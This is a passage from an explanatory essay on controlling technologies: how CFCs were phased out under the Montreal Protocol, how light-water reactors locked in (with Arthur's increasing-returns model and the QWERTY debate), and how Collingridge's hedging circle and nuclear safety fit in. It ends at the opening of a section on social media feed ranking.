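Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. From the 1930s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, and later in spray cans, foams and solvents. The case is almost the reverse of leaded gasoline, where experts warned of the harm at the start and governments did little for decades. For more than forty years nobody suspected that CFCs were harmful. In 1987 governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs, before scientists had shown that these chemicals caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

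### A gas that did nothing

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer behind leaded gasoline, began looking for a safer refrigerant with two colleagues. They chose the compound now called CFC-12, which is neither flammable nor toxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties to a meeting of chemists in 1930 by inhaling the gas and using it to blow out a candle. General Motors and DuPont set up a company to make CFCs under the name Freon. After the Second World War, manufacturers also used CFCs as propellants in spray cans, to make the bubbles in plastic foam and to clean circuit boards.

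CFCs passed every safety test that anyone thought to apply in 1930 because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock measured CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic and found roughly as much as industry had ever produced. He reported in 1973 that it posed "no conceivable hazard". Lovelock knew the gas was accumulating but saw no reason to worry, which illustrates the knowledge side of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of predicting a technology's harms.

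Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would end up. Their answer, which *Nature* published in June 1974, was the stratosphere, the layer of air between about 10 and 50 kilometers up that holds most of the world's ozone. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, and it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. High in the stratosphere this light is strong enough to break a CFC molecule and release a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

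Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, that oxygen atom combines with a free one to form ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine can react with ozone again. Each round turns an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Eventually another reaction ties the chlorine up in a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. If the chance of that is one in 100,000 on each round, a chlorine atom destroys an average of 100,000 ozone molecules first, which is the figure people usually quote.

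CFCs also stay in the air for a long time, about 50 years on average for CFC-11 and 100 for CFC-12. In the mid-1980s the air held roughly 8 million tonnes of CFC-12. Sunlight destroyed about 1% of that each year, or 80,000 tonnes, while people released more than 400,000. Emissions therefore had to fall by at least 80% just to stop the amount from rising. Even if emissions had stopped completely, about 60% of the gas would still have been there fifty years later, because CFCs that have already leaked out of refrigerators cannot be recovered.

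### Thirteen years from theory to treaty

The first response was quick. In the United States about half of all CFCs went into spray cans, and many shoppers gave up the cans as soon as they heard about the threat to the ozone layer. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and federal agencies banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. At that point nobody had observed any loss of ozone, and the case against CFCs was based on laboratory chemistry and a computer model.

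In 1980 the EPA proposed limiting the other uses of CFCs, but the Reagan administration let the plan lapse. The science had also become less alarming. As chemists remeasured reaction rates, the academy's estimate of eventual global ozone loss rose from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984. DuPont wound down its search for substitutes. The use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing, and by 1987 world production of the two main CFCs was back at about its 1974 level, so the ban on spray cans had delayed growth by roughly a decade.

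Parson thinks such delays are typical when scientists discover a new mechanism of harm. He argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that sincere scientific disagreement is inevitable at first, and that it mixes with the arguments of companies that have something to lose.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third in the Antarctic spring. No model had predicted this. The reactions that Molina and Rowland described could not explain it, because the second requires free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the part of the stratosphere where the ozone was disappearing. Some scientists blamed chlorine. Others proposed that winds were bringing up ozone-poor air, or that the solar cycle was the cause.

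When negotiators met in 1986 and 1987, they knew about the ozone hole, which was frightening but had no agreed cause, and they had a well-supported theory that predicted modest ozone losses decades away. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that they had set the hole aside because nobody could explain it. The political scientist Karen Litfin doubts that people could ignore it so easily, and argues that it made precaution much easier to defend. Both may be right, since the negotiators could have left the hole out of their calculations and still worried about it.

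The negotiators relied instead on a large assessment that NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and other agencies published in 1986. It concluded that if emissions of the two main CFCs stayed at their 1980 rate, the world would lose about 9% of its ozone by the second half of the twenty-first century. The United States wanted to go most of the way to a phase-out. The European Community preferred to cap production capacity, which would have left its producers room to grow. On September 16, 1987, in Montreal, twenty-four countries and the Community agreed on a 50% cut.

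A NASA research aircraft was flying into the ozone hole from southern Chile that same month. Its instruments found that where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose sharply, ozone fell. Scientists could now piece the explanation together. In the dark Antarctic winter, ice clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces turn the stable chlorine compounds back into active ones. When the sun returns, chlorine destroys ozone by a route that needs no free oxygen atoms:

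ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

NASA announced the first results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and by more than the models had predicted.

### How the treaty works

The Montreal Protocol set a schedule for five CFCs. Countries had to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below it from 1998. The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, with each gas weighted by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys. The limit applied to the total, so each country could choose where to cut. For example, a country that used 30 weighted units in spray cans, 20 in solvents and 50 in refrigeration could reach the 50% target by eliminating the first two uses, without cutting refrigeration.

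Halving emissions under the 1987 schedule would not have stopped chlorine from rising in the stratosphere, as the arithmetic for CFC-12 shows. But the treaty also required members to review the controls at least every four years, with the help of expert panels on science, environmental effects and technology. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds all members without new ratification. In London in 1990, members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. The treaty was highly corrigible in Collingridge's terms, since members corrected its weak first version in three years, without another thirteen-year delay.

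Members may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty. In 1987 a country might have hoped to stay out and take over the business others were giving up. The trade rule closed most of that market, and staying out became more costly with each country that joined.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. China and India still refused to join, reasonably objecting that rich countries had done most of the damage and owned the patents on the substitutes. The London meeting therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of switching, such as a new production line but not the factory around it. Both countries then joined. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, members agreed in November 2026 on a budget for the fund of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including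 $360 million in new money.

Members can also exempt an essential use from the phase-out. The use must have no feasible alternative and be either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Without this provision, opponents could have cited a single difficult use to argue against the whole schedule.

### Spray cans, refrigerators and inhalers

"CFCs" were really several technologies, and they were entrenched to very different degrees.

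| Use | Main substitutes | What slowed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Propane and butane, pumps, roll-ons | Fire risk in filling plants |
| Cleaning electronics | Water-based cleaners, solder that needs no cleaning | Military and industrial specifications |
| Insulating foam | HCFCs, later pentane | Insulating performance, fire risk |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | HFCs, butane in small units | Long-lived machines, new lubricants |
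| Medical inhalers | HFCs, dry powder | Clinical trials and approval of each product |

Spray cans were used up within months, and manufacturers could fill new ones with a different propellant, so households did not have to replace any equipment. Propane and butane were already available and cheaper than CFCs, although filling plants needed protection against fire.

Electronics firms expected cleaning to be one of the hardest uses of CFCs to give up, because CFC-113 removed grease from delicate parts without damaging them. Part of the obstacle was that American military specifications effectively required the solvent, and many civilian manufacturers followed those specifications. After engineers from industry, the EPA and the Pentagon agreed on a test open to any cleaning method, alternatives spread quickly, and some companies found they could avoid cleaning by changing how they soldered.

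Many refrigerators and air conditioners were already built to use CFCs. The favored substitute for CFC-12, a hydrofluorocarbon called HFC-134a, does not mix with the mineral oil that lubricated existing compressors, so manufacturers needed new oils and redesigned parts. Toxicity tests also took years. American carmakers had converted the air conditioning in their new models by the mid-1990s, but older cars and refrigerators ran for another decade or two on stockpiled or recycled refrigerant. Insulating foam lasts even longer, and CFC-11 is still seeping from foam in the walls of buildings built in the 1970s.

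Asthma inhalers used very little CFC but were the hardest product to convert. The propellant affects how a drug disperses, how large the droplets are and how the valve seals, so a company that changed it had to develop what regulators treated as a new medicine. The first inhalers with HFC propellants appeared in the mid-1990s. The United States did not end sales of CFC versions of albuterol, the most common asthma drug, until the end of 2008. Patients paid part of the cost of switching because the new inhalers were patented, while the old ones had cheap generic versions. Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015) found that privately insured Americans' average out-of-pocket cost for an albuterol prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban.

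### Why it succeeded

A couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. This made the rules easier to enforce, because governments could count the output of a few plants instead of inspecting millions of refrigerators. The industry's small size is also a popular explanation for the treaty, but it cannot explain the timing, because the industry was just as concentrated in 1982, when there was no progress toward an agreement.

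A more cynical version holds that DuPont wanted the treaty because CFCs were a low-margin business with expiring patents, the substitutes would sell for several times the price, and few rivals had the chemists to make them. Some evidence supports this. In 1986 an American industry group dropped its opposition to international limits, and DuPont said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. DuPont also feared that the United States would act alone and leave foreign competitors unregulated.

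However, DuPont did not act as if it had a substitute ready and was waiting for a ban. It had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980. In early March 1988, six months after the signing, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, the panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont then announced that it would leave the CFC business. It had promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. The threat of regulation and the new evidence led DuPont to give way, though its interests seem to have made that easier.

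Spray cans changed in the 1970s because substitutes for CFCs were available. This explains much less about the treaty, because in 1987 the replacements for CFCs in refrigeration, foam and inhalers were mostly untested chemicals or did not exist. The prospect of a shrinking CFC supply gave companies a reason to develop them.

Fear of skin cancer probably mattered more in the United States than elsewhere. The EPA estimated that the 1987 treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the same analysis put the benefits at around $1.4 trillion even if the United States cut its CFCs alone. These long-range estimates depend heavily on assumptions about growth in CFC use and the value of future lives, but the cuts would still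 have been worth making if the benefits had been estimated fifty times too high.

Parson's history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to how people organized the knowledge. In his account, the international assessment of 1986 narrowed what the two sides could argue about because it was too authoritative for either to dismiss. New research alone had not settled anything, since each side could always find a study it liked. For the period after 1987, he stresses the technology panels. Their members were largely engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew what was feasible and could take ideas back to work. The panels kept finding that users could move faster than the schedule required. The treaty's parties tightened the schedule, which gave companies more reason to look for substitutes, and the next panel then had more progress to report.

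This seems the best explanation of why a 50% cut became a phase-out within three years. It explains the signature less well. The signature probably required both the American cost-benefit case and an industry with other products to sell, and the ozone hole probably helped. The explanation also fits Collingridge's advice better than most of his own examples do. The negotiators acted without waiting for proof, and they did not try to get the final answer right in 1987.

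### The world without the treaty

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated an atmosphere in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Ozone holes also opened over the Arctic, and ozone over the tropics had collapsed by the 2050s. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that unchecked growth in their production would have added about 2.5°C to global warming by 2100, partly because the extra ultraviolet light would have stunted the plants that absorb carbon dioxide.

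These simulations assume that nobody acts for eighty years while measurements show the ozone layer getting worse, which is not very plausible. If the Montreal talks had failed, the United States would have had good reason to cut CFCs on its own, and scientists would still have explained the ozone hole. The treaty therefore contributed less than these figures suggest, though even a ten-year delay would have mattered because the gases last so long.

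### The return of CFC-11

By 2010 every member was supposed to have stopped producing CFCs, apart from exempt uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Old foam could not easily account for this, because its emissions should have been declining. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and suspected new production in eastern Asia.

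The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and eighteen companies admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with wind models, to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. By 2019 annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, back to roughly the level of 2008 to 2012.

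The cheating had gone on for about five years without appearing in official reports from the countries concerned. Scientists detected it by measuring the air itself, and they could locate the source only because two stations happened to be downwind. Similar emissions from much of South America, Africa or India would have been far harder to trace. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. They also discussed an unexplained gap between the reported emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, and the larger amounts scientists observe.

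### Substitutes that warm the climate

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not harm ozone, but a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. Scientists had known since the 1970s that gases of this family trap heat, so the warming did not surprise them as the ozone damage from CFCs had. The switch still made sense, because CFC-12 warms the climate several times more than HFC-134a. The problem was that HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year by 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), as HFCs replaced the older gases and more people bought air conditioners.

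That October, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to amend the treaty to phase down HFCs, although HFCs do not deplete ozone. Rich countries began cutting their use in 2019 and must cut it by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045, while a smaller group, mainly hot countries, must cut it by 85% by 2047. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The Ozone Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) gives a range of 0.3°C to 0.5°C from the official 2022 assessment.

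Because HFCs were a new class of chemical, controlling them required a formal amendment, Kigali, which each country has to ratify. Ten years later, 175 of the 198 members have done so. Some of the difficult uses are the same as before. Inhaler makers are now looking for a propellant to replace the HFCs that replaced the CFCs, and aircraft still lack fully viable alternatives for some of their fire extinguishers.

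### When the ozone layer will recover

The 2022 assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme estimated that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to their current policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates. The next assessment may change them. Its executive summary has already been published and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

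Single years are weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a maximum deficit of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept the air inside cold, and says ozone levels within the hole stayed above those of the worst years in the early 2000s.

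A greater threat to the schedule is an exemption in the treaty. Chemical companies may still make ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, or ingredients for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators exempted feedstocks because they assumed only 0.5% would escape. More is escaping than they expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, along with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

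## Nuclear reactor designs: how an early lead becomes lasting

A power company that wants a different reactor design has to build another power station, because the coolant determines the fuel, the pressure vessel, the pumps, the emergency systems and the training of the operators. Makers of spray cans, by contrast, could drop CFCs within months because another gas did the same job in the same can. In the 1950s the nuclear industry still had several designs to choose from. About twenty years later most of the world had settled on the light-water reactor, which American engineers first developed to power submarines.

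### From submarines to power stations

In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator, which slows the neutrons so that they split atoms more readily, and a coolant, which carries away the heat to make steam. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both, but ordinary water absorbs enough neutrons that these reactors need enriched uranium. Canada's CANDU reactors use heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. British and French engineers used graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide gas as the coolant. Heavy water and graphite absorb so few neutrons that both kinds of reactor could run on natural uranium, which suited countries without enrichment plants.

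Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy. A diesel submarine has to surface or raise a snorkel to get air for its engine, but a reactor needs no air. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program, wanted a compact reactor soon, and he chose light water before studies of other designs were complete. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research, wanted to do more research before building a full-scale civilian power station, but it lost the argument. Rickover's team built the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a light-water reactor adapted from a shelved aircraft carrier project.

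By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Its two main reactor suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. Even so, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

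Nobody knew which design would make the cheapest electricity. A 1954 survey of American studies put one type of light-water reactor at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour and another at 6.8. A fast breeder came between them at 6.5, and a graphite reactor cooled by liquid sodium was the most expensive at 10.3. The survey warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

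In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek station in New Jersey for a fixed price and promised power at 4 mills, 60% below what the commission had quoted a year earlier. Under this kind of "turnkey" contract, the manufacturer bears any unforeseen costs, so the buyer has much less reason to hesitate. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. In Europe, American subsidies covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. According to Cowan, Americans were then encouraged when Europeans gave up their own gas-cooled technology for light water, while the rush of American orders reassured Europeans.

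France sold its last gas-graphite plant, to Spain, in 1967. By the end of 1975, CANDU was the only remaining potential competitor to the light-water reactor, according to a history by Irwin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Buyers had committed to light-water reactors well before they knew how the plants would perform. In 1968, the largest one with a year's operation behind it produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

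### Why each order helped the next

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Foxon (2002), in *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation*, lists four sources of increasing returns that the economist Brian Arthur identified, and all four occur in the reactor business. A factory that makes pressure vessels can spread its fixed costs over more of them (scale economies). Builders and operators learn from each plant (learning effects). Buyers become more confident in a design that others have bought (adaptive expectations). A large fleet also supports fuel plants, parts suppliers and a pool of trained operators, which every new owner can use (network effects).

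Regulation can add to these advantages. Foxon argues that rules and institutions develop around a technology and reinforce it. For example, the general design criteria that American regulators adopted in 1971 set requirements for water-cooled plants like those they had already approved. The maker of a gas-cooled reactor had to work out with the regulator which criteria applied and what should replace the rest.

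Buyers' expectations and the network of suppliers and rules probably mattered more than learning about construction. Cowan cites an estimate by Martin Zimmerman that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by another 4%. If learning levels off that fast, a rival could have gained most of the same benefit by building two plants. Learning about construction therefore seems too weak to explain why the rivals fell so far behind.

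### Arthur's model

Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that when returns increase with adoption, chance can decide which technology wins. In his model, two designs, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Each buyer has an obsolete machine to replace and cannot wait, so they choose whichever design is worth more to them at that moment and keep it. Half the buyers are R types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S types, who naturally prefer B.

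Suppose R types value A at 10 and B at 8, S types value them the other way round, and each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.5 to its value. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* have adopted B, the next buyer compares these values:

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R type | 10 + 0.5*a* | 8 + 0.5*b* |
| S type | 8 + 0.5*a* | 10 + 0.5*b* |

At first all buyers follow their own taste. A's lead, *d* = *a* − *b*, goes up by one when an R type arrives and down by one when an S type does, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. But an S type will choose A if

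8 + 0.5*a* > 10 + 0.5*b*, which means *d* > 4.

When A leads by exactly 4, the two designs are worth the same to an S type, who we can assume sticks with B. When A leads by 5, the S type buys A, and so does everyone who comes later. A's lead can then only grow, so A has locked in. By the same reasoning, B locks in when it leads by 5.

The contest therefore ends when *d* reaches 5 or −5. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats it as the classic problem of the gambler's ruin, which has simple solutions:

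chance that A wins = (*d* + 5) / 10

average number of further adopters before one design locks in = (5 − *d*)(5 + *d*)

From an even start, each design has a 50% chance of winning, and the contest lasts 25 adopters on average. If the first buyer is an R type, A's chance rises to 60%. If A leads by 3 adopters, its chance is 80%. A's natural appeal stays the same throughout, so its chance rises only because of the order in which buyers arrive.

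Suppose a government wants to bring buyers back to B after A has locked in. An S type gains 0.5*d* − 2 by choosing A, so the subsidy for choosing B must be larger than that. For each S type, it must be above 0.5 at a lead of 5 and above 23 at a lead of 50. A subsidy just above 23 would only stop the lead from growing, because R types arrive just as often and would still choose A. They would need more than 27 each. To bring the lead from 50 back to 4, where S types choose B unaided, the government would have to pay every newcomer of both types, at a total cost of about 630. This illustrates the control horn of Collingridge's dilemma, since the total cost of reversing the choice grows roughly with the square of the lead. Waiting until the lead has doubled makes reversal about four times as expensive.

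Lock-in depends on how long the designs keep improving. Arthur (1983) points out in an earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that two technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption run out. If each design in the example stopped improving after three adopters, the bonus could never exceed 1.5, which is less than the 2 points by which S types prefer B, so S types would always buy B. Arthur also shows that when returns are constant or diminishing, the two designs end up with equal shares whatever order the adopters arrive in.

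Lock-in is not necessarily harmful, either. In this example it makes no difference overall which design wins, because one type of buyer gets its favorite and the other does not. Lock-in can do harm only if the designs differ in how much they can improve. Suppose each adopter adds 1 to the value of B but still only 0.5 to A. If the first five buyers happen to be R types, a 1 in 32 chance, A locks in anyway. After ten adopters, A is worth 15 to R types and 13 to S types. If those ten had chosen B, it would now be worth 18 and 20. Later buyers would be better off if B had won, but no one gains by being the first to choose it.

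The reactor market only partly fits this model. The model assumes many small buyers whose chance order creates the early lead, but light water's lead came from one very large customer, the Navy. The model also leaves out strategy, and General Electric and Westinghouse deliberately widened light water's lead with their turnkey prices. The Navy's choice was still an accident for the electricity industry, because whether a reactor can run underwater has no bearing on how cheaply it makes power on land.

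### The keyboard dispute

Whether markets lock in inferior technologies is a separate question, which economists have debated mostly using the example of typewriters. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the standard keyboard to show how history can determine an outcome. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys by trial and error in the 1860s and 1870s to stop his machine's type bars from jamming. Typewriters without type bars did not have this problem, and some used a more sensible keyboard, with one row containing ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. By the mid-1890s, however, the industry was moving rapidly to QWERTY.

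David's explanation is touch typing, which came late in the 1880s and used QWERTY from the start. Typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had, and offices wanted the one that most typists knew. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because they could change a machine's keys cheaply, while typists could not easily learn a new layout. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His main evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system was a rival keyboard that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that typists who switched to it would repay the cost of their retraining within ten days.

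In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their 1996 article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors*, describes a Navy study in which fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others who had further training on QWERTY gained only 28%. But the study compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with that of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was then the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

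Later ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found Dvorak's keyboard only about 2% to 6% faster. If the true figure is 5% and retraining takes 83 hours, as it did for the Navy typists, a typist needs 83 / 0.05 = 1,660 hours of typing to make up the lost time, or most of a working year. Retraining would not be worthwhile for someone who types for an hour a day. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that leading products do get replaced, as when DOS displaced the earlier operating system CP/M and then gave way to Windows.

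Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested the idea in a laboratory and found no case in which people stayed with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger was "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). But their subjects did not have to write off power stations or years of training in order to switch.

David replied to the criticism in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, arguing that path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the history that led to it, is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. So evidence that QWERTY is a decent keyboard does not refute his account of how it won. He is right, but this concedes a lot, because the story became famous for its claim that the market had chosen the *wrong* system. Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about keyboards,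 but David's account of why everyone uses the same one still seems sound.

It is unclear whether light water is a better example of harmful lock-in. Cowan writes that people consider it inferior to other technologies, and the heavy-water reactors in his data had a better operating record up to 1987. He notes that this comparison does not control for differences in regulation. When he compares country averages, light water looks much better but is still behind. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors also ran well from the mid-1980s, but the first one ordered took nearly two decades to produce any power. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further than Cowan, stating that light water blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. No one can know that, because those designs were never built in large numbers.

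This problem affects the whole dispute over lock-in. If a technology improves with use, a fair comparison requires a rival that has had as much use, and lock-in prevents the rival from getting it. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that harmful lock-in is hard to demonstrate, but it would be hard to demonstrate even if it were common. Collingridge's argument does not depend on whether it is common, because he was concerned with how difficult and expensive it is to change a technology after a fault appears. Change can be very difficult and expensive even if the technology was the best choice at the start.

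### Forecasts that come true

Collingridge also used what he called the hedging circle to explain why energy planners kept choosing large power stations. A planner has to forecast how much electricity people will want when a new station opens, perhaps ten years later. If the forecast is too low, there will be blackouts, which everyone will notice and blame on the planner. If it is too high, some plant will stand idle, which seems less serious, so planners hedge by overestimating demand.

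Suppose electricity demand might grow by 3% or 7% a year, which comes to 34% or 97% over ten years. The planner builds for 97%. If demand is on course to grow by only 34%, about a third of the capacity will be idle. The company has loans to repay on that capacity, so it cuts its prices and advertises electric heating, and customers buy equipment that uses more power. Demand then rises toward the forecast. The planner concludes that the forecast was right and makes an equally high one for the next decade.

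Genus and Stirling explain that the circle makes expansion look like the safe choice. Planners think of error as failing to meet the forecast demand, so small local generators and energy-saving measures appear riskier than another large station. The circle also undermines monitoring, Collingridge's usual remedy, because the consequences of the mistake look like evidence that the decision was right. Shorter construction times would help by leaving planners with much less uncertainty to hedge against. If a plant takes two years to build, the same two growth rates give increases of 6% and 14%.

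The circle broke, however, when growth in American electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities failed to persuade customers to use as much electricity as forecast, and they cancelled more than a hundred reactors, some of them partly built. These cancellations support Collingridge's view of nuclear power as a leading example of an inflexible technology. The jump from 200 to 926 megawatts was the kind of commitment he warned against, because utilities ordered a generation of large plants before anyone could learn from the first of them.

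### Safe, but hard to change

Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that nuclear power has nevertheless been a success in risk management. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a partial meltdown, exposed the public to so little radiation that projected deaths are zero. Projected deaths from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan also round to zero, although Parson attributes roughly fifty deaths among ill and elderly people to the evacuation. About 35 people died soon after the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, and scientists projected about 4,000 later cancer deaths.

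Parson compares this with coal. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. He imagines replacing all those plants with Chernobyl-type reactors run by Soviet operators, and calculates that the country could have three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. By his own figures, the saving would be about 1,100 lives, since three such accidents would kill about 12,100 people. His death toll for the Fukushima evacuation is probably too low. The prefecture attributes more than 2,000 deaths, mostly among older people, to the hardships that followed the disaster, though some of those who died had fled the tsunami rather than the reactors.

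Parson credits reactor safety to favorable conditions for control, not to a complete understanding of the risks. Serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so experts can learn little about them in advance from calculation or experience. But engineers can build in several independent layers of protection to keep one failure from causing a catastrophe. A fairly small number of competent organizations run the plants and can share what they learn. And because everyone dreads a nuclear accident, hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. As a result, precautions are built into the equipment and daily routines, possibly more than a perfectly informed regulator would demand.

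He adds that a few decades may be too short to judge such risks, and that two of them are not yet under similar control: the disposal of high-level waste, in countries without a sound solution, and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Waste disposal is a good example of what Collingridge feared, because utilities committed themselves to reactors before most governments had decided where to put the spent fuel.

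Parson's evidence on the safety of operating plants is strong, and it refutes the idea that people cannot control a technology whose failures they cannot predict. It does not show that nuclear power is easy to change. A very safe reactor can still be a poor investment that its owner cannot undo. Safety precautions may even strengthen lock-in. Parson notes that major innovations bring back uncertainty about how a complex system might fail, while experience with standardized equipment reduces it. A utility that switched from light water to a gas-cooled design would have to retrain its operators and rewrite its emergency procedures, and it would have far fewer records of how such plants fail.

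## Social media ranking: easy to edit, hard to replace

Unlike a utility that has built the wrong reactor, a social media company that regrets how it orders posts can change a few numbers in a program, test the change on a small group of users, and release it to everyone else within days. By Collingridge's criteria, a ranking system should be one of the easiest technologies to correct. Yet Facebook's staff found serious faults in its ranking in 2018, and the company kept ranking posts in much the same way.

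### How a ranked feed works

Friends, groups and pages produce more posts than most people have time to read. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. A chronological feed puts the newest posts at the top, while a ranked feed starts with the posts the user is most likely to respond to.

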